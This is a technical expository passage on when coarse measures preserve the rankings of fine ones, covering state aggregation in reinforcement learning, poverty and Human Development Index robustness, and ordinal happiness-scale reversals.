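In a square grid with the goal in one corner, moving east from one cell may be the mirror image of moving north from another. We can lump the two cells together only if we match "east" in one with "north" in the other. An *MDP homomorphism* is a map that matches states and actions in this way, with equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each lump. Bisimulation is the special case in which every action keeps its name. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends Hutter's results to maps that also match actions.

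Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, replace lumps with abstract states that are probability distributions over the original states. The same original state can belong to several abstract states. The value of an abstract state is the average of the original values under its distribution.

Suppose every action in every state sends the agent to a state drawn from distribution k₁, distribution k₂, or a mixture of the two. Then two abstract states are enough: "a state drawn from k₁" and "a state drawn from k₂". Under any policy, the agent's state after the next step is again drawn from a mixture of k₁ and k₂, so we can track its future exactly with two numbers.

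Zhao and colleagues prove that in such cases every policy keeps its exact value, provided that the starting position is also such a mixture. The whole ranking is therefore preserved, including for policies that act differently in every original state. They also prove when this is possible. Weighted sums of the abstract states' distributions, with negative weights allowed, must be able to reproduce the next-state probabilities for each combination of a state and an action.

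They describe this requirement as strictly weaker than an MDP homomorphism, which is true in the example with k₁ and k₂. If some action leads to an even mixture of the two, an MDP homomorphism needs at least three abstract states, because it treats the mixture as a third kind of behavior. In Upworld, however, the homomorphism needs fewer abstract states. Every move there leads to a single cell with certainty, which no mixture of other distributions can reproduce. Their requirement therefore gives each of the 40 cells its own abstract state, whereas lumping by row needs only 10. It needs the extra states because it preserves the value of every policy, including those that act differently in different columns.

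The method saves computation by evaluating each policy in the smaller problem. With 1,000 original states and 10 abstract ones, the most computationally intensive step takes on the order of 10 million operations, compared with a billion for the original problem. The method doesn't simplify the objective, since it still chooses an action for each original state and uses all the original rewards.

When the requirement fails, Zhao and colleagues subtract a penalty from a policy's value in the smaller problem and present the result as a lower bound on the policy's true value. Their second algorithm adjusts the policy and the distributions to maximize this penalized value. But one step of the proof relies on the same requirement, and the bound doesn't always hold.

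For example, take states 1, 2 and 3 with rewards of −1, 0 and 1, only one action, and a starting state chosen uniformly at random. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and state 3 leads to 2 or 3 with equal probability. Combining all three into one abstract state with equal weights gives a value of 0. The penalty is also 0, because it depends only on one step ahead, and the average reward after one step is still 0. After two steps the average reward is −1/4, and it stays negative from then on. With γ = 0.5, the true value is about −0.13, below the supposed lower bound of 0.

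Zhao and colleagues compared their algorithms with seven others on three types of problem: FourRooms, a grid divided into four rooms with doorways between them; networks of queues; and *weakly coupled* problems, which consist of several smaller problems with limited connections. They report that their algorithms trained faster than classical lumping methods and produced policies of competitive quality. These experiments support the approximate algorithm better than its stated guarantee does, but only for problems like the ones tested.

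### Lumps that change during learning

Most of the methods so far take the groups of states as given or need the solution to construct them. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, let an agent learn its groups and its policy together. The agent tries to maximize its expected return minus a fixed penalty for each group, so a finer division is worthwhile only if it raises expected return by more than the added penalty.

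Their analysis separates the error due to the spread of optimal values within a lump from the error due to having to follow the same rule throughout it. If the optimal values in any lump differ by at most 0.2, following the shared rule loses at most 0.05 of value in a single step, and γ is 0.9, then the optimal values in the smaller problem are within (0.2 + 0.05)/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 of the true ones.

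The second source can be large even when the first is zero. Suppose a lump contains two equally likely states. In one, going left gains 1 and going right gains nothing, and in the other the gains are reversed. Both states are worth 1 to an agent that can tell them apart, but any rule that treats them alike gains only 0.5 on average. Guan and colleagues show a similar case in a grid, where an agent in a large lump has to choose its direction at random and can get stuck in one spot. Dividing the lump solves the problem.

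Their algorithm therefore compares Q-values, not just state values, because the Q-values show that the two states need different actions. It arranges the possible lumps in a tree, in which each large square of a grid divides into four smaller ones. The agent estimates Q-values for each current lump and for its possible parts. If these Q-values differ enough, the agent splits the lump, and if the parts of a larger square are alike, it merges them. The lumps change more slowly than the policy so that the agent can adapt to each division before the next change.

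Guan and colleagues report that their agents used substantially fewer states, needed less experience to learn and replanned faster than agents using a standard learning method without lumps. The learned lumps also carried over to related tasks. Like Abel and colleagues, they judge a set of lumps by how well the resulting policy performs. The weight of each state within a lump depends on how often the agent visits it under its current policy, so estimates from the smaller problem may still be wrong for a policy that would visit the states in other proportions.

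## Poverty and development indices: theorems and country data

The poverty *headcount* is the share of a population whose income is below a poverty line, so it is a pass-or-fail measure like the coarse one in the running example. A policy that changes people's incomes corresponds to a plan in that example, and the share of people at each income corresponds to a probability.

Suppose five people have incomes of 2, 5, 9, 15 and 30, and the poverty line is 10. Three of them are poor, so the headcount is 60%. If the poorest person gives 1 to the person with 9, the incomes become 1, 5, 10, 15 and 30. The headcount falls to 40%, even though total income is unchanged and the poorest person has lost half their income.

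Trying to minimize the headcount can misdirect aid in a similar way. A government that has 1 to give and wants the lowest headcount must give it to the person with 9, because the same gift wouldn't bring either of the other two up to the line.

### Measuring how poor the poor are

In *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984) introduced a family of measures that can also take account of how far people are below the line:

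P_α = (1/n) × Σ [(z − y)/z]^α

Here n is the size of the whole population, z is the poverty line, y is a poor person's income, and the sum runs over the poor. The fraction in brackets is the person's gap, their shortfall as a share of the line. When α is 0, every poor person counts as 1, and the result is the headcount. When α is 1, the result is the *poverty gap*, the average gap in the population, counting everyone above the line as 0. When α is 2, a person with twice the gap counts four times as much. As α grows, the measure depends more and more on the poorest person alone.

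| Measure | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount (α = 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Poverty gap (α = 1) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Squared gap (α = 2) | 0.18 | 0.212 |

Only the squared gap gets worse. The poverty gap stays the same because it gives the poorest person's loss of 1 the same weight as the other person's gain of 1. If the poorest person had given away 2, the poverty gap would have risen to 0.30, since the part of the other person's gain above the line doesn't reduce it. A government with 1 to give away would choose the poorest person if it used the squared gap, but would have no reason to prefer any of the three if it used the poverty gap.

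*The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010) traces this family of measures to a project on food poverty in Kenya and explains how α determines what a measure takes into account. If α is above 0, poverty rises whenever a poor person loses income. If α is above 1, it also rises when a poor person gives money to a less poor person. If α is above 2, such a transfer raises poverty even when an equal transfer in the opposite direction takes place among less poor people.

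The stable-mix condition shows when the headcount is enough. The poverty gap equals the headcount H multiplied by I, the average gap among the poor, so if I is the same under two policies, the headcount ranks them correctly by poverty gap. In the example, H fell from 0.6 to 0.4 while I rose from 0.47 to 0.70. The squared gap also depends on inequality among the poor:

P₂ = H × [I² + (1 − I)² × C²]

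C² is the variance of poor people's incomes divided by the square of their average income. If I and C² stay the same, the headcount also ranks policies in the same order as the squared gap.

A more detailed measure can still have the headcount's problem. In 1976 the economist Amartya Sen proposed H × [I + (1 − I) × G], where G is the Gini coefficient among the poor, a measure of inequality that is 0 when their incomes are equal. Sen designed the measure to account for inequality among the poor, but the transfer in the example lowers it from 0.37 to 0.32 because fewer people are poor afterwards. Sen's measure can also rise for a whole country when poverty falls in one region and stays the same in the others. Foster and colleagues point out that this can't happen with their measures, because a country's score is the population-weighted average of its regions' scores.

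Some people defend the headcount. Atkinson notes in *On the Measurement of Poverty* (1987) that if a minimum income is a basic right, the number of people deprived of it may be exactly what matters. In that case the fine measure also has only two values, and the transfer in the example is an improvement. The economist Harold Watts objected that the hardships of poverty don't suddenly begin or end when someone crosses a particular line. Whether the headcount reverses the right ranking therefore depends partly on a moral question that can't be settled with data.

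### Agreement at every cutoff

People also disagree about where the line should be. The statistician Arthur Bowley, a pioneer of poverty measurement in Britain, described his own line as "arbitrary, but intelligible". In 1920 Bowley gave evidence for the employers at an inquiry into dock workers' pay. As Atkinson recounts, the union leader Ernest Bevin bought the diet Bowley had recommended and brought a plate with a few scraps of bacon, fish and bread to the hearing. Bevin asked whether that was enough breakfast for a man who carried heavy bags of grain all day.

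One response is to test for first-order dominance by comparing two distributions at every possible poverty line. If the share of people below the line is never larger in the first distribution than in the second, every increasing measure of wellbeing ranks the first at least as high as the second.

List all the incomes that occur in either distribution, from lowest to highest, as y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on. Let u(y) be the wellbeing that comes with income y, and let S(y) be the share of people with an income of at least y. We can build up each person's wellbeing in steps, starting from u(y₀) and adding the gain from each income level that the person reaches. Average wellbeing is then

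u(y₀) + [u(y₁) − u(y₀)] × S(y₁) + [u(y₂) − u(y₁)] × S(y₂) + …

None of the gains in brackets is negative, because wellbeing never falls as income rises. If one distribution's share S is at least as large as another's at every level, each term in its sum is at least as large too, and so is the total.

The converse also holds. If one distribution has a larger share of people below some line than another, a measure that rises steeply at that line and hardly at all elsewhere ranks it lower. All increasing measures therefore rank two distributions the same way exactly when the shares below every cutoff give that ranking.

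In the running example, the formula becomes

fine value = 4 × S(4) + 2 × S(6) + 4 × S(10)

where S is now the probability of getting at least that much. The coarse measure is S(6) alone. The sure 6 has the larger S(6), 1 to 0.5, but the coin flip between 4 and 10 has the larger S(10), 0.5 to 0, and that outweighs it. The cutoffs disagree, so the ranking depends on the sizes of the steps. If the best outcome were worth 7 instead of 10, the coin flip would be worth 5.5 and the sure 6 would be better.

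Dominance holds whatever the sizes of the steps between levels, so it needs only an ordinal scale. Researchers can therefore apply the same test to answers in a happiness survey.

The mathematics comes from the study of risk. Shorrocks and Foster (1988), in *Poverty Orderings*, applied it to poverty lines, and *Poverty orderings and welfare dominance* (1988) links agreement between headcounts at all lines to agreement between welfare functions. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, includes the easily missed condition that everyone has the same utility function. Suppose one person's income rises from 10 to 21 while another's falls from 20 to 11. The new distribution dominates the old one, although the second person loses almost half their income. If that person has a large family to feed, the change could reduce overall welfare.

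Atkinson extends the test to families with different needs. The extended test requires agreement on which types of family need more, but not on how much more. It adds up the population over levels of need as well as income, which makes dominance harder to establish.

### When the cutoffs disagree

Atkinson applied the test to the United States, using poverty lines from 50% to 150% of the official one (from 75% for comparisons with 1974). At every line, the headcount was higher in 1982 than in 1974 or 1979, so people who disagreed about which of these lines to use could still agree that the headcount had risen. This doesn't establish that every poverty measure had risen, because the data didn't cover lines below half of the official one.

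The comparison between 1974 and 1979 depended on the poverty line. The headcount was the same in both years at the official line, but it was higher in 1979 at lower lines and higher in 1974 at higher lines. Anyone who looked only at the official line would have missed the increase in the number of very poor people.

Agreeing on the official poverty line doesn't remove this problem. Atkinson proved that all continuous poverty measures that never rise when incomes rise give the same ranking only if headcounts also give that ranking at the official line and at every lower one.

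A weaker test, called second-order dominance, can rank more distributions. It compares shortfalls per person rather than headcounts, where the shortfall is the amount of money needed to bring everyone up to a given poverty line. If one distribution's shortfall per person is no larger than another's at every line, it ranks at least as high on every increasing measure for which an extra dollar is never worth more to a richer person than to a poorer one.

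It works because we can build any measure of this kind by adding up shortfalls below different lines. For example, suppose income counts fully up to 5, half between 5 and 10, and not at all above 10. A person's wellbeing is then 7.5 minus half their shortfall below 5 and minus half their shortfall below 10. Someone with an income of 2 has shortfalls of 3 and 8, so their wellbeing is 7.5 − 1.5 − 4 = 2.

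The test ranks the distributions before and after the transfer, which the headcounts can't do because the headcount falls for a line of 10 but rises for a line of 2. The total shortfall rises for every line between 1 and 10 and stays the same for every other line, so no measure of the kind just described shows the transfer as an improvement. The headcount for a line of 10 does, but it isn't such a measure, because it puts more weight on a dollar that lifts somebody over the line than on a dollar that goes to a poorer person.

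In the United States, the shortfall per person at the official poverty line was larger in 1979 than in 1974, and Atkinson shows that the same is true for some range of lines around it. A third test, which compares squared gaps at every line, ranks still more distributions but covers only measures that also give extra weight to transfers among the poorest.

### Deaths and growing populations

All of these tests compare shares of the people who are alive, so they can give the wrong answer when poverty causes deaths. If the person with an income of 2 dies, the remaining incomes are 5, 9, 15 and 30. The headcount falls from 60% to 50%, and the new distribution passes the strictest test of improvement because no poverty line has a larger share of people below it than before.

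Foster and colleagues describe a correction by Kanbur and Mukherjee, who keep counting people who die early until they would have reached a normal lifespan, at the low income they would have been expected to have. The correction is hard to apply because it requires estimates of those incomes and of how many years of life were lost to poverty.

Using shares also hides changes in the number of poor people. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 53.4% in 1981 to 50.9% in 2005, while their number rose from 212 million to 388 million. Economists usually use the share and conclude that poverty fell, but people who work directly with the poor may reasonably conclude that it rose.

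### Indices that combine several dimensions

Income is only one part of how well people live. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme publishes, combines health, education and standard of living. It scores each on a scale from 0 to 1, and until 2009 the index was the plain average of the three scores. Countries with the same average therefore had the same HDI, even if their scores for health, education and standard of living differed.

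Nobody knows the correct weights for the three dimensions, so there is no single fine measure to compare the index with. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, ask whether changing the weights would reverse the ranking of two countries. They call a comparison *fully robust* if no choice of weights reverses it.

The central theorem is that a country ranks at least as high as another under every set of nonnegative weights exactly when it scores at least as high in every dimension. If it does, any weighted average of its scores is at least as high. If it scores lower in some dimension, putting all the weight on that dimension ranks it lower.

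Like first-order dominance, full robustness needs only an ordinal scale. Measuring health by the logarithm of life expectancy, for example, still gives the country with the longer life expectancy the higher score, so the same comparisons are fully robust. The result also applies to the version of the HDI in use since 2010, which takes the cube root of the product of the three scores.

### How far the weights can move

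All the weight on one dimension is an extreme choice, so Foster and colleagues also measure how far the weights can move before a comparison flips. Let A be the leading country's advantage on the index, and let B be the other country's largest advantage in any single dimension. Now move a fraction r of the total weight from the original weights to that dimension. The leading country's advantage becomes (1 − r) × A − r × B, which reaches zero when

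r = A / (A + B)

This r is the comparison's robustness level. If the other country has no advantage in any dimension, B is 0 and r is 100%. With three equally weighted dimensions, a comparison whose r is at least 25% holds for every weighting that gives each dimension at least a quarter of the total weight.

Data for 2004 show that the gap between two countries on the index can be a poor guide to robustness:

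| Country | Health | Education | Standard of living | HDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.925 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Sweden | 0.922 | 0.982 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| Ireland | 0.882 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.956 |
| Canada | 0.919 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.950 |

Australia leads Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland leads Canada by the same amount. Australia is ahead of Sweden in all three dimensions, so their comparison is fully robust. Canada is ahead of Ireland in health by 0.037, which gives r = 0.006/(0.006 + 0.037), or about 14%. In an earlier version of the paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) found that Canada moves ahead if the weight on health rises from 33% to 43%, with five percentage points taken from each of the other two dimensions, and few people could say with confidence that 33% is the better choice.

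A larger gap doesn't guarantee full robustness. Iceland leads the United States by 0.012, twice Australia's lead over Sweden, but the United States has the higher standard of living, and r is about 28%.

Among all 177 countries in the 2004 data, 69.7% of pairs are fully robust, and about 92% have an r of at least 25%. Among the top ten, only 4 of the 45 pairs are fully robust, and 20 have an r of at least 25%. The least robust is Switzerland's lead over the Netherlands, with an r of 0.6%. The high figure for all countries is probably due largely to pairs at very different levels of development, whose order is usually clear without an index. The order of countries close together in the table attracts more attention, and it often depends on the weights.

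Norway stays first among the top ten countries as long as each dimension has at least 27% of the weight, although much of the order below it can change within that limit. The limit comes from Norway's least robust lead in this group, over Iceland, which has an r of 19.5%.

### Why some indices are more robust than others

A comparison is fully robust only if all the dimensions agree on it, so an index has many such comparisons when countries that do well in one dimension also tend to do well in the others. If the HDI's three dimensions were unrelated, one country would be ahead in all three in only about a quarter of pairs. In the 2004 data, health and education are the two dimensions that agree least, and they rank about 78% of pairs the same way. The fully robust share can't be higher than that, and it is not far below, at 69.7%.

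The share is much lower for some other indices. Foster and colleagues found that only 6.5% of pairs were fully robust in an index of economic freedom with ten dimensions. They also examined an index of environmental performance at three levels of detail:

| Number of dimensions | Fully robust pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47.4% |
| 6 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1.5% |

The data and the countries' overall scores are the same in all three rows. The version with two dimensions looks more robust because it fixes the weights within each category and varies only the balance between categories. If the weights within categories are also open to dispute, 47.4% overstates the agreement. Anyone who reports a robustness figure should therefore say which weights were allowed to change.

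Disagreement between the dimensions lowers robustness, but adding dimensions doesn't by itself. Foster and colleagues prove that replacing one dimension with several copies of it leaves robustness unchanged, as long as the copies together keep its original weight.

If the dimensions of an index always agree, every comparison is fully robust to the choice of weights, but any one dimension would give the same ranking and the others are redundant. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013) examine this connection between robustness and redundancy in *Composite Indices*. An index is most useful as a summary when its dimensions disagree, but its ranking then depends most on the weights.

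The stated weights can also be misleading. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) describes a dean who evaluates staff by giving equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three scores are uncorrelated and publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total, so the ranking depends mostly on them.

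The robustness level r also depends on scaling. Doubling the scores in one dimension has the same effect on the ranking as doubling its weight, so it can change r, although it can't change which comparisons are fully robust. Cherchye and co-authors studied the 2002 HDI, allowing the scaling, the weights and the method of combining the dimensions to change together, and found that nearly 75% of comparisons could reverse, a much less reassuring result than the one for weights alone.

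### Has a country improved?

Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, studied changes within countries over time. They object to testing all possible weights, because an index that puts all its weight on one dimension no longer combines several. They assume people can agree on a minimum and a maximum weight for each dimension, and they count an improvement as robust if it holds for all weights within those limits. Checking a few extreme combinations of weights is enough, because a weighted average changes linearly with the weights.

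They applied this to 123 countries between 1980 and 2013. Health and education could each have between 10% and 70% of the weight, and income between 5% and 80%. From 1985 to 1990, the average of the three scores rose in 106 countries, but the rise was robust in only 80. When a rise was not robust, income was usually the reason, since it went up and down more than health and education did.

Seth and McGillivray divided the years from 1980 to 2013 into six periods and found that only 33 of the 123 countries improved robustly in all six. With the version of the HDI in use since 2010, the number was 36. They call these results striking, with serious implications for using the HDI to assess changes over time.

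But six robust improvements in a row is a demanding standard, and some of the other countries had periods in which the index itself fell. Over the whole span from 1980 to 2013, the index rose in all 123 countries, and the rise was robust in 110. The HDI is therefore much better evidence of progress over three decades than over five years. Likewise, countries at a single date were easier to rank when their levels of development differed greatly.

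### Partial and complete rankings

Dominance tests leave some pairs unranked. Atkinson accepts this, arguing that partial answers are better than none, and agrees with Sen that we shouldn't give up on measuring something because it is difficult. Foster and colleagues want publishers of indices to report how robust their rankings are, much as statisticians report the uncertainty of their estimates.

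The usual argument for a complete ranking is that decisions need one. For example, a lender with money for only one of two countries has to rank them. Paruolo and colleagues note that institutions use indices for practical purposes such as deciding who is eligible for international loans.

Treating unranked countries as equal can lead to a contradiction. In the 2004 data, Ireland is unranked against both Australia and Sweden because it has a higher standard of living and worse health than either. If unranked countries were equal, Australia and Sweden would both be equal to Ireland and so to each other, but Australia is ahead of Sweden in every dimension.

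The lender can use the index to complete the ranking. As long as every dimension has some weight, the index never contradicts a comparison that holds under every choice of weights, so the choice matters only for the remaining pairs. The ranking of those pairs depends on a judgment about what is important, and the lender should be able to defend that judgment.

Even then, ranking Ireland above Canada can be wrong by at most 0.037, whatever the correct weights are. That is Canada's lead in health, equal to about two years of life expectancy on the scale used at the time. The robustness level, r, doesn't show this limit because it is a ratio. It is 10% both for a lead of 0.001 on the index against a disadvantage of 0.009 in one dimension and for a lead of 0.02 against a disadvantage of 0.18, but the second ranking could be wrong by twenty times as much. A lender choosing between two countries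 therefore needs to know the largest disadvantage as well as r.

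## Happiness surveys with a few answer categories

The General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Two people who both choose "pretty happy" can still differ in how happy they are. Economists who doubt a poverty line can try another one on the same income data, but a happiness survey records only the chosen categories, so researchers have no finer values to regroup.

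Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that such answers almost never settle which of two groups is happier on average. Their first example is this pair:

| Group | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| B | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Group A looks happier. If the answers are scored 2, 1 and 0, group A averages 0.65 and group B averages 0.60. Group A's average remains higher under any other scores that keep the answers in the same order.

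Scoring the answers this way treats everybody who gives the same answer as equally happy. Many economists instead assume that happiness varies continuously and that each answer covers a range of it. Suppose happiness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group, and people in both groups switch from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" at 0 and from "pretty happy" to "very happy" at 1. Choosing 0 and 1 only sets the zero point and the unit. The percentages giving each answer then determine each group's mean μ and standard deviation σ (how spread out the group is).

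In group A, 55% of people are below 0 and 80% are below 1. In any normal distribution, 55% of cases lie below a point 0.126 standard deviations above the mean, and 80% lie below a point 0.842 standard deviations above it. So

0 = μ + 0.126σ and 1 = μ + 0.842σ

which gives σ = 1.40 and μ = −0.18. The same calculation for group B, with 85% of people below 1, gives σ = 1.10 and μ = −0.14. Group B now has the higher mean, although its answers look worse.

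This happens because group A needs a wider curve to fit more people above 1 while keeping 55% below 0. A bell curve is symmetric, so widening it adds very unhappy people as well as very happy ones. Since more than half of the group is below 0, the mean is also below 0, and widening the curve while keeping that share fixed lowers the mean further. Bond and Lang note that normal curves give such perverse results when the middle person in a group chooses one of the end answers. In American data, that person usually chooses the middle answer, "pretty happy".

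### Why the fitted curves cross

Their main theorem doesn't depend on such odd cases. Take two groups where the fitted means agree with the impression that the answers give:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Fitted mean | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Fitted standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Group B has the higher mean, but its curve is also wider, so a larger share of group B than of group A falls below any cutoff under −0.163. Neither group therefore has first-order dominance over the other.

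Stretching the happiness scale below −0.163 by a factor of c, while leaving the rest unchanged, preserves the order of people's happiness. It also leaves every answer the same, because the stretched part lies entirely within "not too happy". The new scale therefore fits the survey exactly as well as the old one. But group B has more people in the stretched part, so its mean falls faster as c increases, and group A's mean becomes higher when c reaches about 18.

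The theorem generalizes this to any two groups whose happiness follows the same kind of unbounded distribution with different means (m₁ and m₂) and different spreads (s₁ and s₂). Their cumulative curves, which show the share of people below each level, cross at

u* = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

The difference between the means equals the area between the two curves, counted as positive on one side of the crossing and negative on the other. Stretching the scale enough on the side that favors the lower-ranked group makes the area there larger than the area on the other side, which reverses the ranking. The stretch has to be at the bottom of the scale if the group with the higher mean is also more spread out, and at the top if it is less spread out. The ranking can't be reversed this way if the two groups have identical spreads, but in large samples two estimated spreads are practically never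 identical.

The theorem does not limit how strong the stretch must be. A factor of 18 among the least happy is a strong assumption, and other pairs of groups would need a far larger factor.

### Reversals in well-known findings

Bond and Lang applied the argument to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered housing vouchers by lottery to families in poor neighborhoods. Among families who used a voucher to move to an area with little poverty, 26.2% said they were very happy and 17.4% not too happy. Among comparable families who were not offered a voucher, 24.2% said they were very happy and 28.8% not too happy. When normal curves are fitted to these answers, the movers have a higher mean happiness, 0.60 against 0.44, but the other families' happiness is more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.79 against 0.63.

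To reverse the ranking, Bond and Lang replaced each happiness level x with e^(cx), which stretches the top of the scale. A group's mean becomes

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

so a large spread raises it. The two groups have equal means at c = 1.33, and beyond that the families who didn't move are happier on average. At c = 1.33, each step up the original scale is worth about 3.8 times as much as the step below it. Moving may have made both extreme unhappiness and extreme happiness rarer, and these answers can't rule that out. Bond and Lang consider the direct evidence from the same experiment, such as fewer symptoms of depression, much stronger than the happiness answers.

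They also reversed a finding by Stevenson and Wolfers that American women became less happy relative to men between 1972 and 2006. This reversal requires stretching the bottom of the scale so severely that the range for "pretty happy" is about 48 times as wide as the range for "very happy". A much milder stretch at the bottom reverses the American version of the *Easterlin paradox*, the observation that average happiness has not risen as the country has grown richer.

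Country rankings can also change a lot. Bond and Lang ranked 57 countries by happiness using answers from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Ghana came first when they strongly stretched the top of the scale and 55th when they stretched the bottom just as strongly. Britain stayed between second and eighth throughout. The correlation between the two extreme rankings was only 0.16.

The published version, *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019), reverses standard results in nine areas of happiness research by stretching the scale in ways it calls plausible. It also tests, and consistently rejects, the assumption that different groups use the same cutoffs, on which every comparison described so far relies.

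But researchers can't choose a new scale for each finding. Reversing the result on moving to a less poor area requires stretching the top of the scale, while reversing the Easterlin paradox requires stretching the bottom, and Bond and Lang acknowledge that no single assumption obviously does both. They suggest that people might agree on the "Tolstoy assumption", that unhappiness varies far more than happiness. Under that assumption, moving very likely did make people happier.

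### Spacing between answers

These examples raise two separate problems. First, the steps between answers may be unequal. Going from "not too happy" to "pretty happy", for example, may be a bigger change than going from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Second, people who give the same answer may differ in happiness, and may differ more in one group than in another. In terms of the stable-mix condition, the first problem is which scores to give the lumps, and the second is whether the average inside a lump is the same for both groups.

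Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, give an exact test for the first problem. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the gaps between the scores of neighboring answers, then

change in average score = g₁ × (change in share above cutoff 1) + g₂ × (change in share above cutoff 2) + …

As with poverty lines, if the share of people above the cutoff changes in the same direction at every cutoff, average happiness also changes in that direction, whatever the gaps between the scores assigned to the answers. If the shares change in different directions, making some gaps large enough reverses the result. The test also works in regressions that control for other influences. The researcher runs one regression for each cutoff and compares the signs of the coefficients.

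The percentages that Bond and Lang report for two of their examples pass this test, and the Easterlin paradox fails it:

| Change | Share at least "pretty happy" | Share "very happy" | Can new spacing reverse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a less poor area | +11.4 points | +2.0 points | No |
| Women's lead over men, from 1972–76 to 1998–2006 | −1.5 points | −3.8 points | No |
| Growth in American GDP per person, per unit of its logarithm | +2.5 points | −5.4 points | Yes |

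In the last row, growth went with fewer people in both the top and bottom categories. If the gaps in happiness between adjacent categories are equal, the loss at the top outweighs the gain at the bottom, so growth goes with lower average happiness. It goes with higher average happiness if the gap between the bottom and middle categories is more than 2.11 times the gap between the middle and top.

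To judge whether that is realistic, Kaiser and Vendrik compared the three-answer question with a ten-point life satisfaction question from another survey of Americans that year. Based on the share of people giving each answer, "not too happy" corresponds roughly to points 1 to 5, "pretty happy" to 6 to 8, and "very happy" to 9 and 10. The average scores in these ranges are 4.14, 7.30 and 9.28, so the lower gap is about 1.6 times the upper one. A ratio of 2.11 is not much more extreme, and Kaiser and Vendrik accept that a reversal may be plausible here.

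The reversal would be weak, however, because the positive effect of growth is not statistically significant even if the upper gap shrinks to nothing. When Kaiser and Vendrik allow for a steady trend over time, growth is associated with improvements at both cutoffs, so no spacing can reverse the result. They warn that this result probably reflects business cycles rather than long-run growth.

Reversals become less plausible as the number of answers rises. Kaiser and Vendrik analyzed 557,999 responses from a German survey that asks about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. With a full set of controls, no spacing of the answers reverses the positive effect of household income. Without controls, the effect reverses if each gap between adjacent answers is 24.1 times as large as the one below it. The gap between 9 and 10 would then be more than two trillion times as large as the gap between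 0 and 1.

### Differences inside an answer

Changing the spacing between the answers can't reverse the results on moving or on women's happiness, so Bond and Lang's reversals of them depend on differences among people who gave the same answer. In the experiment on moving, the fitted curves cross at 1.20, which is inside "very happy". The reversal therefore requires the happiest 17% or so of the families who didn't move to be much happier than the happiest 17% of the movers, even though the survey recorded "very happy" for both groups.

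Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative. A normal curve has no upper or lower end, so the more spread-out group always has more people far enough out in both tails, whether or not anyone has observed them. Real happiness is presumably limited, at least by human biology.

But differences within a category can change the ranking of averages even when they are finite. Bond and Lang give the example of acting, where average pay is fairly high but most people earn very little. If a survey sorts actors and members of a steadier profession into three pay bands, the profession with more people in the higher bands can easily have the lower average pay. A scale with eleven answers leaves less room for this than one with three. In the experiment on moving, which used three answers, about a quarter of people chose the top one.

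Comparing medians avoids part of the problem, because stretching the happiness scale doesn't change who is in the middle of each group or which of those two people is happier. But with only three answers to choose from, both middle people often give the same one, and ranking them still requires an assumption about how happiness varies among people who give that answer. In the experiment on moving, both say "pretty happy". Under the fitted normal curves, the median mover is happier, and stretching the scale doesn't change this.

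The median can also reverse the ranking given by the mean. In the running example, a group with values of 0, 6 and 6 has a higher median than a group with values of 4, 4 and 10, but its mean is 4 and the other group's is 6. If average happiness is what matters, the median is itself a coarse measure. For instance, it can stay the same when a program helps only the unhappiest fifth of a population.

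Liu and Netzer proposed another approach, which uses the time people take to answer (Kaiser and Lepinteur, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, 2026). It relies on the finding that people decide faster when they are further from a cutoff. Somebody who says "very happy" at once is probably well above the cutoff, while somebody who hesitates is probably close to it. Response times therefore contain information about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer, which Bond and Lang had to assume. Comparing two groups this way works only if hesitation means the same thing in both, and slow reading, for example, could be mistaken for doubt.

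Kaiser and Lepinteur tested for this problem more directly in a British survey in September 2024. People first rated their life satisfaction with a whole number from 0 to 10, then marked their exact position on a continuous slider. If the whole numbers hid important differences, the two measures would give different estimates of how satisfaction varies with income, unemployment, age and so on. The estimates were nearly identical, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

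This is good evidence that differences hidden within each answer matter little on eleven-point scales. It is weaker evidence about the three-answer questions in most of Bond and Lang's examples, because those questions group far more people under each answer. The slider also ends at 10, so it can't show whether some people at the top are much happier than others.

### How people space the answers

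The remaining question is how unevenly people space the answers on their scales. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure this unevenness from 0 to 1 by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighboring answers by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means equal gaps, and 1 means that a single gap takes up the whole scale.

In April 2026 they surveyed 1,127 adults online, 578 in the United States and 549 in Britain. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then saw a line with a slider for each number. With 0 and 10 fixed at the ends, they moved the other numbers until the distances matched how they had understood the scale when answering. The sliders started in random positions so that the screen didn't suggest equal spacing. Participants first had to show that they could set up a given uneven pattern, and then had to spend at least a minute on the task.

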